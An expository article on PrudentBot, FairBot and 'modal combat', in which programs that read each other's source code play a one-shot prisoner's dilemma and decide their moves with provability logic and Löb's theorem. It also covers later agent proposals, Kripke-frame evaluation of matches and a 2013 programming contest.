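# PrudentBot and modal combat: unexploitable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

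## Programs that read each other's code, and the logic they use

PrudentBot is a computer program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against another program, with each able to read the other's source code. It cooperates with itself and some other programs, and it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues introduced PrudentBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and worked out its behaviour using provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The paper grew out of an April 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. According to a comment on LaVictoire's blog post announcing the paper, which has the same title, people at the workshop soon began calling matches between these programs "modal combat".

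PrudentBot is a repaired version of a simpler program, FairBot. FairBot already contains most of the logic, so it makes sense to start there.

### The game

Each player in a prisoner's dilemma either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The payoffs below list the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

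Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. If both players defect for that reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In a repeated game a player can punish defection in later rounds, but this game has only one round.

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know of each other's rationality should still be able to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this line of thought "superrationality". It holds that players who reason alike will choose alike, so they need only compare mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, with mutual defection, which gives each 1. Many decision theorists do not accept that players will choose alike because they are similar. The problem is more tractable if each player can read the other's complete description before the game starts. Ken Binmore suggested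 in the 1980s that machine players might exchange such descriptions, though he still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

Suppose two people each write a program. Program X receives the source code of program Y as input, Y receives the source code of X, and each returns C or D. X(Y) denotes the move X makes against Y. Each person gets the points their program earns. The old argument for defecting no longer works, because each person chooses a program, and changing that program can change what the other one does.

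Two programs ignore their input altogether. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. A more interesting one, which Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) each described, now goes by the name CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own and cooperates if and only if the two are identical. (A program can get hold of its own text by a standard trick known as quining.)

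CliqueBot against CliqueBot is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither author can gain by switching programs alone. Vladimir Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) gives the argument. If your opponent has submitted CliqueBot, you get 2 by submitting CliqueBot too. If you submit anything else, your opponent's CliqueBot defects and you get at most 1.

The program cooperates only with an identical copy of itself, so adding a comment or a space to one copy makes the two defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that even the two original versions would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. A programmer could add a list of approved programs, but would have to think of every acceptable partner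 in advance.

A program can run its opponent's code and copy the resulting move. This works against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but when two such programs meet, neither ever returns an answer, because X runs Y on X's code, which means running X on Y's code, which means running Y again. Adding randomness is one way to avoid this. The "ε-grounded Fair Bot" in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2022) cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. Barasz and colleagues instead replaced simulation with proof.

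### Unexploitable programs

A player gets the worst payoff in the game, 0, by cooperating with a defector. Barasz and colleagues call an agent X *unexploitable* if this never happens to it, meaning that there is no program Y for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D.

The definition is demanding in that it covers every possible opponent, including those designed with knowledge of X's source code. DefectBot still meets it easily, because it never cooperates. CliqueBot meets it too. The ε-grounded Fair Bot narrowly fails, because it cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time. Unexploitability is therefore a safety condition and doesn't measure how many points a program earns. It is harder to be unexploitable while still cooperating with a wide range of programs.

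### What Peano arithmetic can and cannot prove

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. Source code is text, and a fixed coding scheme turns any text into a number, so "program X returns C when its input is Y" becomes a statement about numbers. Proofs are also text, so "there is a proof of P in PA" is a statement of arithmetic too. Logicians write it □P and read the box as "it is provable in PA that". The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction.

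Three facts about the box do most of the work:

- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. (A proof is a finite object, and PA can check it.)
- PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. (Put the two proofs together.)
- PA proves that if □P, then □□P.

The list does not include "if □P, then P" because PA does not prove it for every P, even though everything PA proves about the numbers is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result. Löb's theorem states that *if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.* PA can therefore prove that it is reliable about P only if it can prove P itself.

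The proof uses a self-referential sentence. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Inside PA, assume □S. Then there is a proof of "□S → P", which is equivalent to S, and by the third fact there is also a proof of □S. Together these give a proof of P, so □P holds, and P follows by the starting assumption. PA has therefore proved "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. So PA proves S, hence it proves □S, hence it proves P. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares this to a well-known joke proof that Santa Claus exists, built on the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument from a paradox into a theorem.

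Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is ⊥. The statement "if □⊥, then ⊥" means that PA proves no contradiction. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

This limits what PA can prove about programs that search for proofs. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that PA has no proof of some particular sentence would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. PA can therefore never prove that an unlimited search for a proof in PA will fail, though it can often prove that one will succeed.

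PA proves that DefectBot defects against every program X. But PA cannot prove the sentence "PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with X", because PA cannot prove that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The remedy is to add the missing assumption as an axiom. PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent (¬□⊥). PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 still can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out.

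### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. In symbols:

FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

No such proof exists for DefectBot, so FairBot defects against it. More generally, FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates too, so the opponent does.

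Consistency alone would not be enough here. The system PA plus the false axiom □⊥ ("PA proves a contradiction") is consistent, because by Gödel's theorem PA can't refute the axiom. Suppose a FairBot relies on this system and faces an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. The system proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects. Consistency is enough against opponents that are sure to finish their computation, because PA can reproduce any finite computation step by step, and a false proof about its result would produce a contradiction.

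Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, without an infinite regress. Each copy cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates, a rule that looks consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. By FairBot's definition, PA proves that if "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is provable, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The search finds the proof, and both copies return C.

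The one-line proof assumes that the two players are the same program, which is also the only case CliqueBot could handle. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two differently written FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two source codes, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
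2. So PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves that □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Chaining the last two steps, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

The argument above doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text, so a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot specified in recursion theory, whereas the two CliqueBots failed to cooperate. The programs can also use different axioms, as long as both of their formal systems include a common core, such as PA, that can carry out the argument. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" will cooperate with one that uses PA+1, though the two systems contradict each other. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's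 Dilemma*, the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which doesn't prove anything, also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a proof-based FairBot.

The same reasoning does not show that two FairBots defect against each other. The mirror image of step 1 would be that if PA proves that the first FairBot defects, then the second one defects. But FairBot defects only when there is *no* proof that its opponent cooperates. To get from "there is a proof that the other defects" to "there is no proof that the other cooperates", PA would need to prove that it doesn't prove both, and that is the consistency claim it can't prove. The mirrored step 1 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. The asymmetry arises because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If a program instead defected if and only if PA proved that its opponent defects, two copies of it would defect against each other by the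 same one-line argument.

An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs. A finite FairBot checks all proofs up to some length N and defects if it finds nothing. Barasz and colleagues note that it also cooperates with itself once N is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. They concede that the computation might be intractably long.

Vladimir Slepnev proved the self-cooperation result, and the 2014 paper reproduces the proof with Slepnev's permission. The idea first appeared in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), which Slepnev posted on the forum LessWrong under the name cousin_it. In it, Slepnev posed a puzzle about two programs that each look for a proof that both will return the same value. Slepnev had studied the subject for four days by then and offered only a "tentative proof" that the programs cooperate. Slepnev's 2012 draft restated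 the result for programs that cooperate regardless of "coding style or comments". Slepnev did not at first draw on the older academic work on CliqueBot. In a discussion under *AI cooperation is already studied in academia*, Slepnev recalled searching for earlier papers with the wrong keywords and later finding them by accident.

FairBot's one clear weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. PA proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates too and earns 2 points. Defecting, as DefectBot does, would earn 3 points at no risk, because CooperateBot would still cooperate. PrudentBot keeps FairBot's test and adds a second one to catch this case.

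## PrudentBot: what it checks and why

PrudentBot takes the source code of its opponent X and runs two tests.

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves X(PrudentBot) = C
       and PA+1 proves X(DefectBot) = D:
        return C
    return D
```

The first test is the same as FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second checks whether the opponent's cooperation is conditional. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

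A proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot amounts to a proof in PA that *if PA is consistent*, X defects against DefectBot. The box for PA can therefore express both tests:

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D])

LaVictoire tried to build an agent like this in 2012, under the name Masquerade. Masquerade worked out how its opponent would play against two "masks", DefectBot and a version of FairBot, and picked the mask that earned more. It then checked that the opponent would treat Masquerade the way it treated that mask. The first version failed. The second cooperated with itself and with a more elaborate FairBot but not with the original one, LaVictoire recalls in the post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues. To cooperate, the original FairBot would have needed a PA proof of which mask earned more. That depends on FairBot defecting against DefectBot, which PA can't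 prove. The group found nothing better until Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program to compute the outcomes of such matches.

### The four results

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, defects against CooperateBot, and cooperates with both FairBot and itself.

PrudentBot is unexploitable provided that PA is sound, because the first test protects it just as it protects FairBot. The second test can only turn cooperation into defection, so it adds no risk of exploitation.

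PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because the second test fails. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1 proves everything that PA proves. PA+1 would therefore be inconsistent if it also proved that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, as the second test requires.

*Cooperates with FairBot.* PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and hence that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes the second test, which leaves only the first:

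PB(FB) = C ↔ □[FB(PB) = C]

FB(PB) = C ↔ □[PB(FB) = C]

These are the same two statements that hold for a pair of differently written FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

For this to work, PA itself has to prove both lines, because FairBot searches only for proofs in PA. PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it only needs to prove that *PA+1 has a proof* of it. PA can check such a proof line by line without accepting the axiom it relies on, a shortcut that Masquerade's comparison of masks did not offer.

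PrudentBot cooperates with itself. By the same reasoning as for FairBot, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot passes its own second test. The condition for cooperation then reduces to PB(PB) = C ↔ □[PB(PB) = C], and PB(PB) = C follows by Löb's theorem.

### Why the second test needs a stronger system

Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both tests. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if and only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, which amounts to PA proving a contradiction:

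FB(DB) = C ↔ □⊥

"FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent, within PA, to "PA is consistent". PA can't prove that, so FairBot fails the second test and the match ends in mutual defection. The weakened PrudentBot also fails its own test, because it too cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent (□⊥). It is still unexploitable and still defects against CooperateBot, but both are also true of DefectBot.

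PrudentBot can use systems other than PA and PA+1. PrudentBot(m,n) is the version that uses PA+m for the first test and PA+n for the second, where PA+0 is PA, so the original is PrudentBot(0,1). PrudentBot(m,n) defects against DefectBot if PA+m is consistent, and PA+k can prove that it defects exactly when k is greater than m. Two PrudentBots therefore cooperate exactly when each one's n is greater than the other's m. LaVictoire gave this condition in a comment under the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, after first replying that PrudentBots of different strengths would always cooperate.

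When PrudentBot(0,1) plays PrudentBot(1,2), both defect. The second agent's test succeeds because 2 is greater than 0. The first agent's test fails because it needs PA+1 to prove that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't do. The first agent therefore defects, and the second defects because it has no proof that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots using PA and PA+1 would have cooperated.

PrudentBot(0,100) and PrudentBot(99,1000) cooperate, since 100 exceeds 99 and 1000 exceeds 0. For a contest, LaVictoire would use PA in the first test and PA+N, for some large N, in the second, and saw no simple downside to this. Raising n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, because its safety depends only on the first test.

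An example from 2026 shows what the original version misses. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

X(Z) = C ↔ □□[Z(X) = C]

If PA is sound, this double-box FairBot is unexploitable, because whenever PA proves that a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists, that proof does exist and the opponent does cooperate. The agent also cooperates with itself. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with itself, then PA also proves that it proves this, so the agent cooperates. This implication is itself provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent cooperates with itself.

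PrudentBot nevertheless defects against the double-box agent. Against DefectBot, that agent cooperates if and only if □□⊥, meaning that PA proves its own inconsistency. To rule this out, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. Both agents therefore defect and earn 1 point each, instead of the 2 they would each earn by cooperating. The double-box agent does pass the second test of PrudentBot(0,2), and those two cooperate. But PrudentBot(0,2) and a triple-box FairBot would both defect for the same reason, and the pattern continues with each added box, so no fixed n lets PrudentBot(0,n) cooperate with every agent in the series.

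### Why PrudentBot consults a third program

PrudentBot checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot, even though DefectBot isn't in the match. Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot can't avoid some check of this kind.

The result concerns modal agents, which are programs whose move is fixed by a formula of provability logic about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler modal agents. An agent's rank is the number of layers of simpler agents in its definition. FairBot has rank 0 because its formula refers only to the opponent's move against FairBot, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula also refers to the opponent's move against DefectBot. The theorem is that any rank 0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

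If X is an agent of rank 0, a formula φ determines its move against an opponent Z. The only input to φ is the statement "Z cooperates with X", which appears in φ only inside boxes.

1. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that there is such a proof.
2. The existence of such a proof is FairBot's condition for cooperating, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
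3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, as it does with everyone.
4. The statement fed into φ is therefore provably true for both opponents, and PA proves that φ gives the same answer for both. X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

FairBot and CooperateBot differ only in how they treat programs that might defect, so the difference doesn't affect a rank 0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot. Requiring provable cooperation adds little restriction, because FairBot cooperates with X only if there is a proof that X cooperates with it.

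One might try to get around the theorem by checking the same statement in two proof systems. Such an agent would defect if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, cooperate if only PA+1 proves it, and defect if neither does, because an opponent whose cooperation is too easy to prove probably cooperates unconditionally. This agent never has to check how its opponent acts against another program. It is unexploitable if PA+1 is sound, and it defects against CooperateBot because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates.

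It also cooperates with itself. Each copy cooperates only if PA has no proof that the other does. A PA proof that a copy cooperates would therefore also prove that PA fails to prove something, and hence that PA is consistent. But if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it has no proof that either copy cooperates. This argument also works in PA+1, so PA+1 proves that both copies get past the first step. Each copy then cooperates if and only if PA+1 proves that the other does, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem, which also holds for PA+1.

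The same feature prevents mutual cooperation with FairBot. PA can't prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects, and the agent, being unexploitable, defects too. Giving FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't help. If the stronger system had a proof that the agent cooperates, PA could check that proof and so prove that FairBot cooperates, and the agent would then defect at its first step.

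### Whether to defect against CooperateBot

PrudentBot's extra check is there to earn it one more point from CooperateBot, and not everyone will agree that a good agent should take that point. Barasz and colleagues themselves raise the objection that FairBot's cooperation with agents that trust it blindly may be a virtue.

They answer that people too readily picture CooperateBot as a person, and offer the common cold as a counterexample. You have to decide whether to go out and infect your friends or stay at home. The virus could also "choose" to mutate and put you in hospital, from where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. One can write the payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return for it not mutating.

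LaVictoire makes the point more generally in the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues. He argues that anything in nature that doesn't predict your actions behaves like a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that you don't owe rocks concessions for not having fallen on you. On this view, you cooperate to influence someone whose behaviour depends on yours, and you gain nothing by cooperating when the other side would have done the same anyway.

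In a footnote, Barasz and colleagues consider a person who trusts you and would be hurt if you defected. If you care about the other side's welfare as you care about your friends' health, the payoffs change and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it.

I think the reply works for the game as defined, because the payoffs are supposed to cover everything the player cares about, including kindness to those who trust.

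 It does assume that no third party reacts to how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot, and one can write opponents that do.

### Proposals to replace the DefectBot test

Even someone who wants to defect against CooperateBot may dislike the way PrudentBot identifies it. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". You want to know whether the opponent would defect against *you* if you defected, and how it treats DefectBot is only a stand-in for that.

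The post itself is about a different way to write FairBot, based on an idea of James Payor's. Let P be "I cooperate" and Q be "my opponent cooperates". The Payorian FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's:

P ↔ □(□P → Q)

This turns out to be equivalent to the ordinary FairBot, as *Is there only one FairBot?* points out. But it suggests a natural second condition, and the post's author proposed a Payorian PrudentBot that also requires the opponent to defect if the agent provably defects:

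P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ □(□¬P → ¬Q)

The author later found a problem that "seems fatal". Against FairBot, Q is equivalent to □P, so the second condition requires PA to prove that if it proves ¬P, it doesn't also prove P, which is again the consistency of PA. The formula also fails against every other opponent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both P and ¬P, and the two conditions would then require the opponent to both cooperate and defect. Proving both conditions therefore means proving that PA is consistent, so the agent always defects, even against a copy of itself.

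Moving the second condition to PA+1, as PrudentBot does, restores the agent's cooperation with FairBot. But the agent consults no third program, and Barasz and colleagues show that letting a formula mention the agent's own move doesn't raise the agent's rank. The agent therefore has rank 0, and by the theorem about rank 0 it cooperates with CooperateBot.

The commenter who disliked the DefectBot test had suggested another agent, SharkBot. It keeps the Payorian FairBot's condition and adds a weaker second condition, which requires it to be *possible* that SharkBot's provable defection would lead the opponent to defect. The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and FairBot, and that it defects against CooperateBot and more "stupid agents" than PrudentBot does, but gave no proof.

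If "possible" means "PA doesn't refute it", this conjecture is false. SharkBot also has rank 0, so it can't both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, SharkBot's first condition holds trivially, and its second reduces to the consistency of PA+1, which is true but not provable in PA. SharkBot therefore cooperates, while FairBot finds no proof of this and defects. Another participant had warned that this translation of "possible" strays from the proposal's intended meaning, and hoped for a better one.

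That participant also sketched an agent based on proof length. It would look for a proof that it can obtain mutual cooperation, then search somewhat longer for a proof that it could defect and still receive cooperation. If the longer search found nothing, it would cooperate. The second search is limited so that an opponent can verify that the agent won't find a late reason to defect. The participant had not yet checked whether the idea works.

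## How matches are computed, in theory, in software and in contests

Every match so far has needed its own argument using Löb's theorem, and such arguments are easy to get wrong, as the conjecture about SharkBot shows. For modal agents, a mechanical method finds the outcome of a match in a few steps without searching for proofs.

### What counts as a modal agent

Formally, X is a modal agent of rank k if there is a formula φ of provability logic and a finite list of modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

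X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C)

Barasz and colleagues also require every mention of an opponent's move in φ to be inside a box, so the agent can respond to what is provable about its opponent's moves, but not to the moves directly.

Here are the four main agents in this form, with p for "Z cooperates with this agent" and q for "Z cooperates with DefectBot".

| Agent | Formula | Rank |
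|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ (always true) | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ (always false) | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. A modal agent makes the same move against two opponents if PA proves that they always act alike, but CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against a copy with an extra comment in it.

The requirement that the Ys have lower rank prevents circular definitions. PrudentBot's move against X depends on X's move against DefectBot, whose definition refers to no other agent. Kramár (2015), in *Infinite Modal Combat*, studied agents whose definitions never reach a bottom level. Earlier work had shown that some of these, called ProcrastinationBots, cooperate with each other. Kramár extended this result to a wider class of agents and showed that it fails in the most general case.

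### Why the boxes give exactly one answer

Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge proposed in 2011 looking for consistent combinations of moves among strategies that respond to each other's output. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several such combinations or none, so the approach doesn't determine what a program should do. If two programs each copy the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, while if one copies and the other does the opposite, no combination is consistent.

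Boxes remove both problems. Take a statement P that is true if and only if PA does *not* prove P:

P ↔ ¬□P

This would be a contradiction without the box, but as written it has a solution, "PA is consistent", and every other solution is provably equivalent to that one.

Two theorems of provability logic make this general. The first is that if p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes, some formula ψ without p solves the equation, meaning that ψ ↔ φ(ψ) is provable. The second is that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

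Barasz and colleagues apply both to a match. X's formula gives X's move in terms of Y's, and Y's formula gives Y's move in terms of X's. Substituting one into the other gives an equation for X's move in terms of itself, with every mention inside a box. They solve the matches against simpler agents first and substitute those results too. The solution contains no variables, only ⊥, boxes and connectives such as "and" and "not", and PA proves that X cooperates with Y if and only if this formula holds. The outcome therefore depends only on the two agents' formulas, whatever language the agents are written in.

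### Filling in the worlds

To find out whether such a formula is true, picture a line of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world makes every statement either true or false. Connectives work as usual within a world, and ⊥ is false everywhere. The only special rule is for the box:

*□P is true at world n if P is true at every world below n.*

World 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0.

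Logicians call an arrangement of worlds like this a Kripke frame, hence the title of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. In this frame, Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction. Suppose "□P implies P" holds at every world. □P is automatically true at world 0, so P holds there. That makes □P true at world 1, so P holds there too, and so on for every later world.

The calculation for a match goes like this:

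1. At world 0, set every boxed statement to true and read both players' moves off their formulas.
2. At each following world, keep a boxed statement true only if it was true at the previous world and the statement inside the box was true there too. Then read off the moves again.
3. Stop when all the boxed statements have the same values as at the previous world. The moves at that point are the real ones.

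Any side matches, such as the opponent against DefectBot, go through the same steps in parallel.

The process always stops because the formulas contain only finitely many boxed statements, and each can change from true to false but never back. Once two neighbouring worlds agree on all the boxed statements, nothing changes in the worlds above them. The number of worlds to fill in is therefore at most slightly more than the number of different boxed statements.

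The table shows the moves of the first-named player.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

PrudentBot's first test against DefectBot, □p, is true at world 0, as every boxed statement is. It is false at world 1 because DefectBot defects at world 0.

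CooperateBot always passes the first test. The second test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where q means that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, which is true at every world. At world 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so the implication inside the box holds and PrudentBot still cooperates at world 1. At world 1, ¬□⊥ is true but ¬q is false, so the implication does not hold and the test fails from world 2 upwards.

In PrudentBot's match with FairBot, the second test depends on the side match between FairBot and DefectBot, shown in the first row. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, which the condition ¬□⊥ excludes, so the test passes at every world. Each player then cooperates at a world if the other cooperated at all lower worlds. Both therefore cooperate at world 0, which has no lower worlds, and at every world above it. PrudentBot's match with itself works the same way, since its row against DefectBot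 is identical to FairBot's.

World n is one where PA+n is inconsistent and all the weaker systems are consistent. At world 0 PA itself is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot. At world 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, so PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, which is false. If PA is sound, all these systems are consistent, so none of the numbered worlds actually occurs. The real situation lies above them all, and an agent's actual move is the one that persists as n grows.

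The worlds also show how strong a system is needed to prove the result. PA+n proves a player's move exactly when that move is the same at world n and every world above it. PA is enough to prove that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1, and proving that it defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2, which agrees with the proofs by Barasz and colleagues.

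In these terms, PrudentBot(0,n) ignores worlds 0 to n−1 when it checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot. The double-box FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, and each further box adds one more such world, so no single n is enough for the whole series.

PrudentBot's action can take arbitrarily many worlds to settle, depending on its opponent. Suppose an agent cooperates if the statement □□…□⊥, with K boxes, is true and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The K-box statement is true at worlds 0 to K−1 and false from then on, so the agent's actual action is to defect against everyone. When it plays PrudentBot, both players cooperate at all worlds below K. At world K the agent switches to D, but PrudentBot still cooperates because its action depends on the worlds below. PrudentBot switches to D at world K+1. With K = 100, proving that PrudentBot defects takes PA+101.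 LaVictoire and colleagues claim only that for each pair of agents in their paper, some PA+n settles the match.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies modal agents in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. In the ordinary game, each player can guarantee an even chance by tossing the coin. Players who choose among modal agents have no such guarantee, because whatever probability distribution over agents one player uses, the other has a reply that wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

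### Programs that compute the results

The evaluator that helped the group find PrudentBot is written in Haskell. It takes two modal agents and returns their moves, and Barasz and colleagues also used it to check the results in their paper. According to LaVictoire's announcement of the paper, the same tools made it much easier to prove general theorems about modal agents. The code later moved to a public repository of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

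Two researchers then extended it to a decision procedure called modal UDT. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the procedure looks for an action that it can prove would lead to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action. The researchers tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box and leave a second one. The program returned the default action, whichever action that was. This contradicted a proof the researchers had already worked out on a whiteboard. They rechecked that proof, found a mistake in it, and then proved by hand that the program was right.

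Jaime Sevilla wrote another implementation of modal combat in the Wolfram Language, with some added utilities, though it is very inefficient.

### Contests

An evaluator can compute the result of a match between two formulas, but in an ordinary programming contest each program gets only the other's source code and a time limit. Alex Mennen ran such a contest on LessWrong in the summer of 2013, shortly after the workshop where modal combat got its name. Entrants submitted programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round against every other and had ten seconds to answer. A program that gave no valid answer was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if facing a defector.

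LaVictoire said in the comments on the announcement that he wouldn't enter a program that searches for proofs, because it would always run out of time before it found the Löbian ones. He suggested that the organiser could instead accept formulas as entries and compute the matches with Kripke frames. Alternatively, entrants could agree on a format for modal agents, so that a program could check whether its opponent was in that format and, if so, calculate the outcome directly.

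The contest drew 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two entries scored 38 and 36. All three programs ignored their opponent's code and chose at random, with Sy's favouring defection. Luck played a large part. Three equivalent programs, which always cooperated, scored 24, 26 and 28.

A reader later ran the whole contest 100 more times and averaged the scores. A program by an entrant called Quinn came first with 37.08, and Sy's program came third with 34.95. Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators, but against every other program it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that tried to simulate it risked exceeding its own time limit and scoring 0 instead of 1.

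HonoreDB's entry most resembled PrudentBot. It ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise it simulated the opponent and copied the result. It scored 23 points, placing second from last, and averaged 26.43 in the repeat runs, placing fifteenth. I would not infer much about PrudentBot's logic from these results, since HonoreDB had hastily cut the program down because of bugs, and it timed out against Quinn's entry.

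No one seems to have published results from a tournament among modal agents, though a commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* has talked about coding such a tournament.

### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems carry over to programs with limited searches if the limits are suitable. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, worked out the version of Löb's theorem that such programs need.

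Let FairBot_k be the finite FairBot that checks all proofs of up to k characters. Critch shows that FairBot_k cooperates with itself for all large enough k. This may be surprising, because a proof that the other copy cooperates seems to require following its search through all those proofs, and a record of that search would be far longer than k characters. A shorter proof is possible because one general argument covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k takes little more than writing that number down, and a million has only seven digits. The "parametric" in the title of Critch's paper refers to k. The result also covers pairs of different programs that will cooperate on the basis of a proof.

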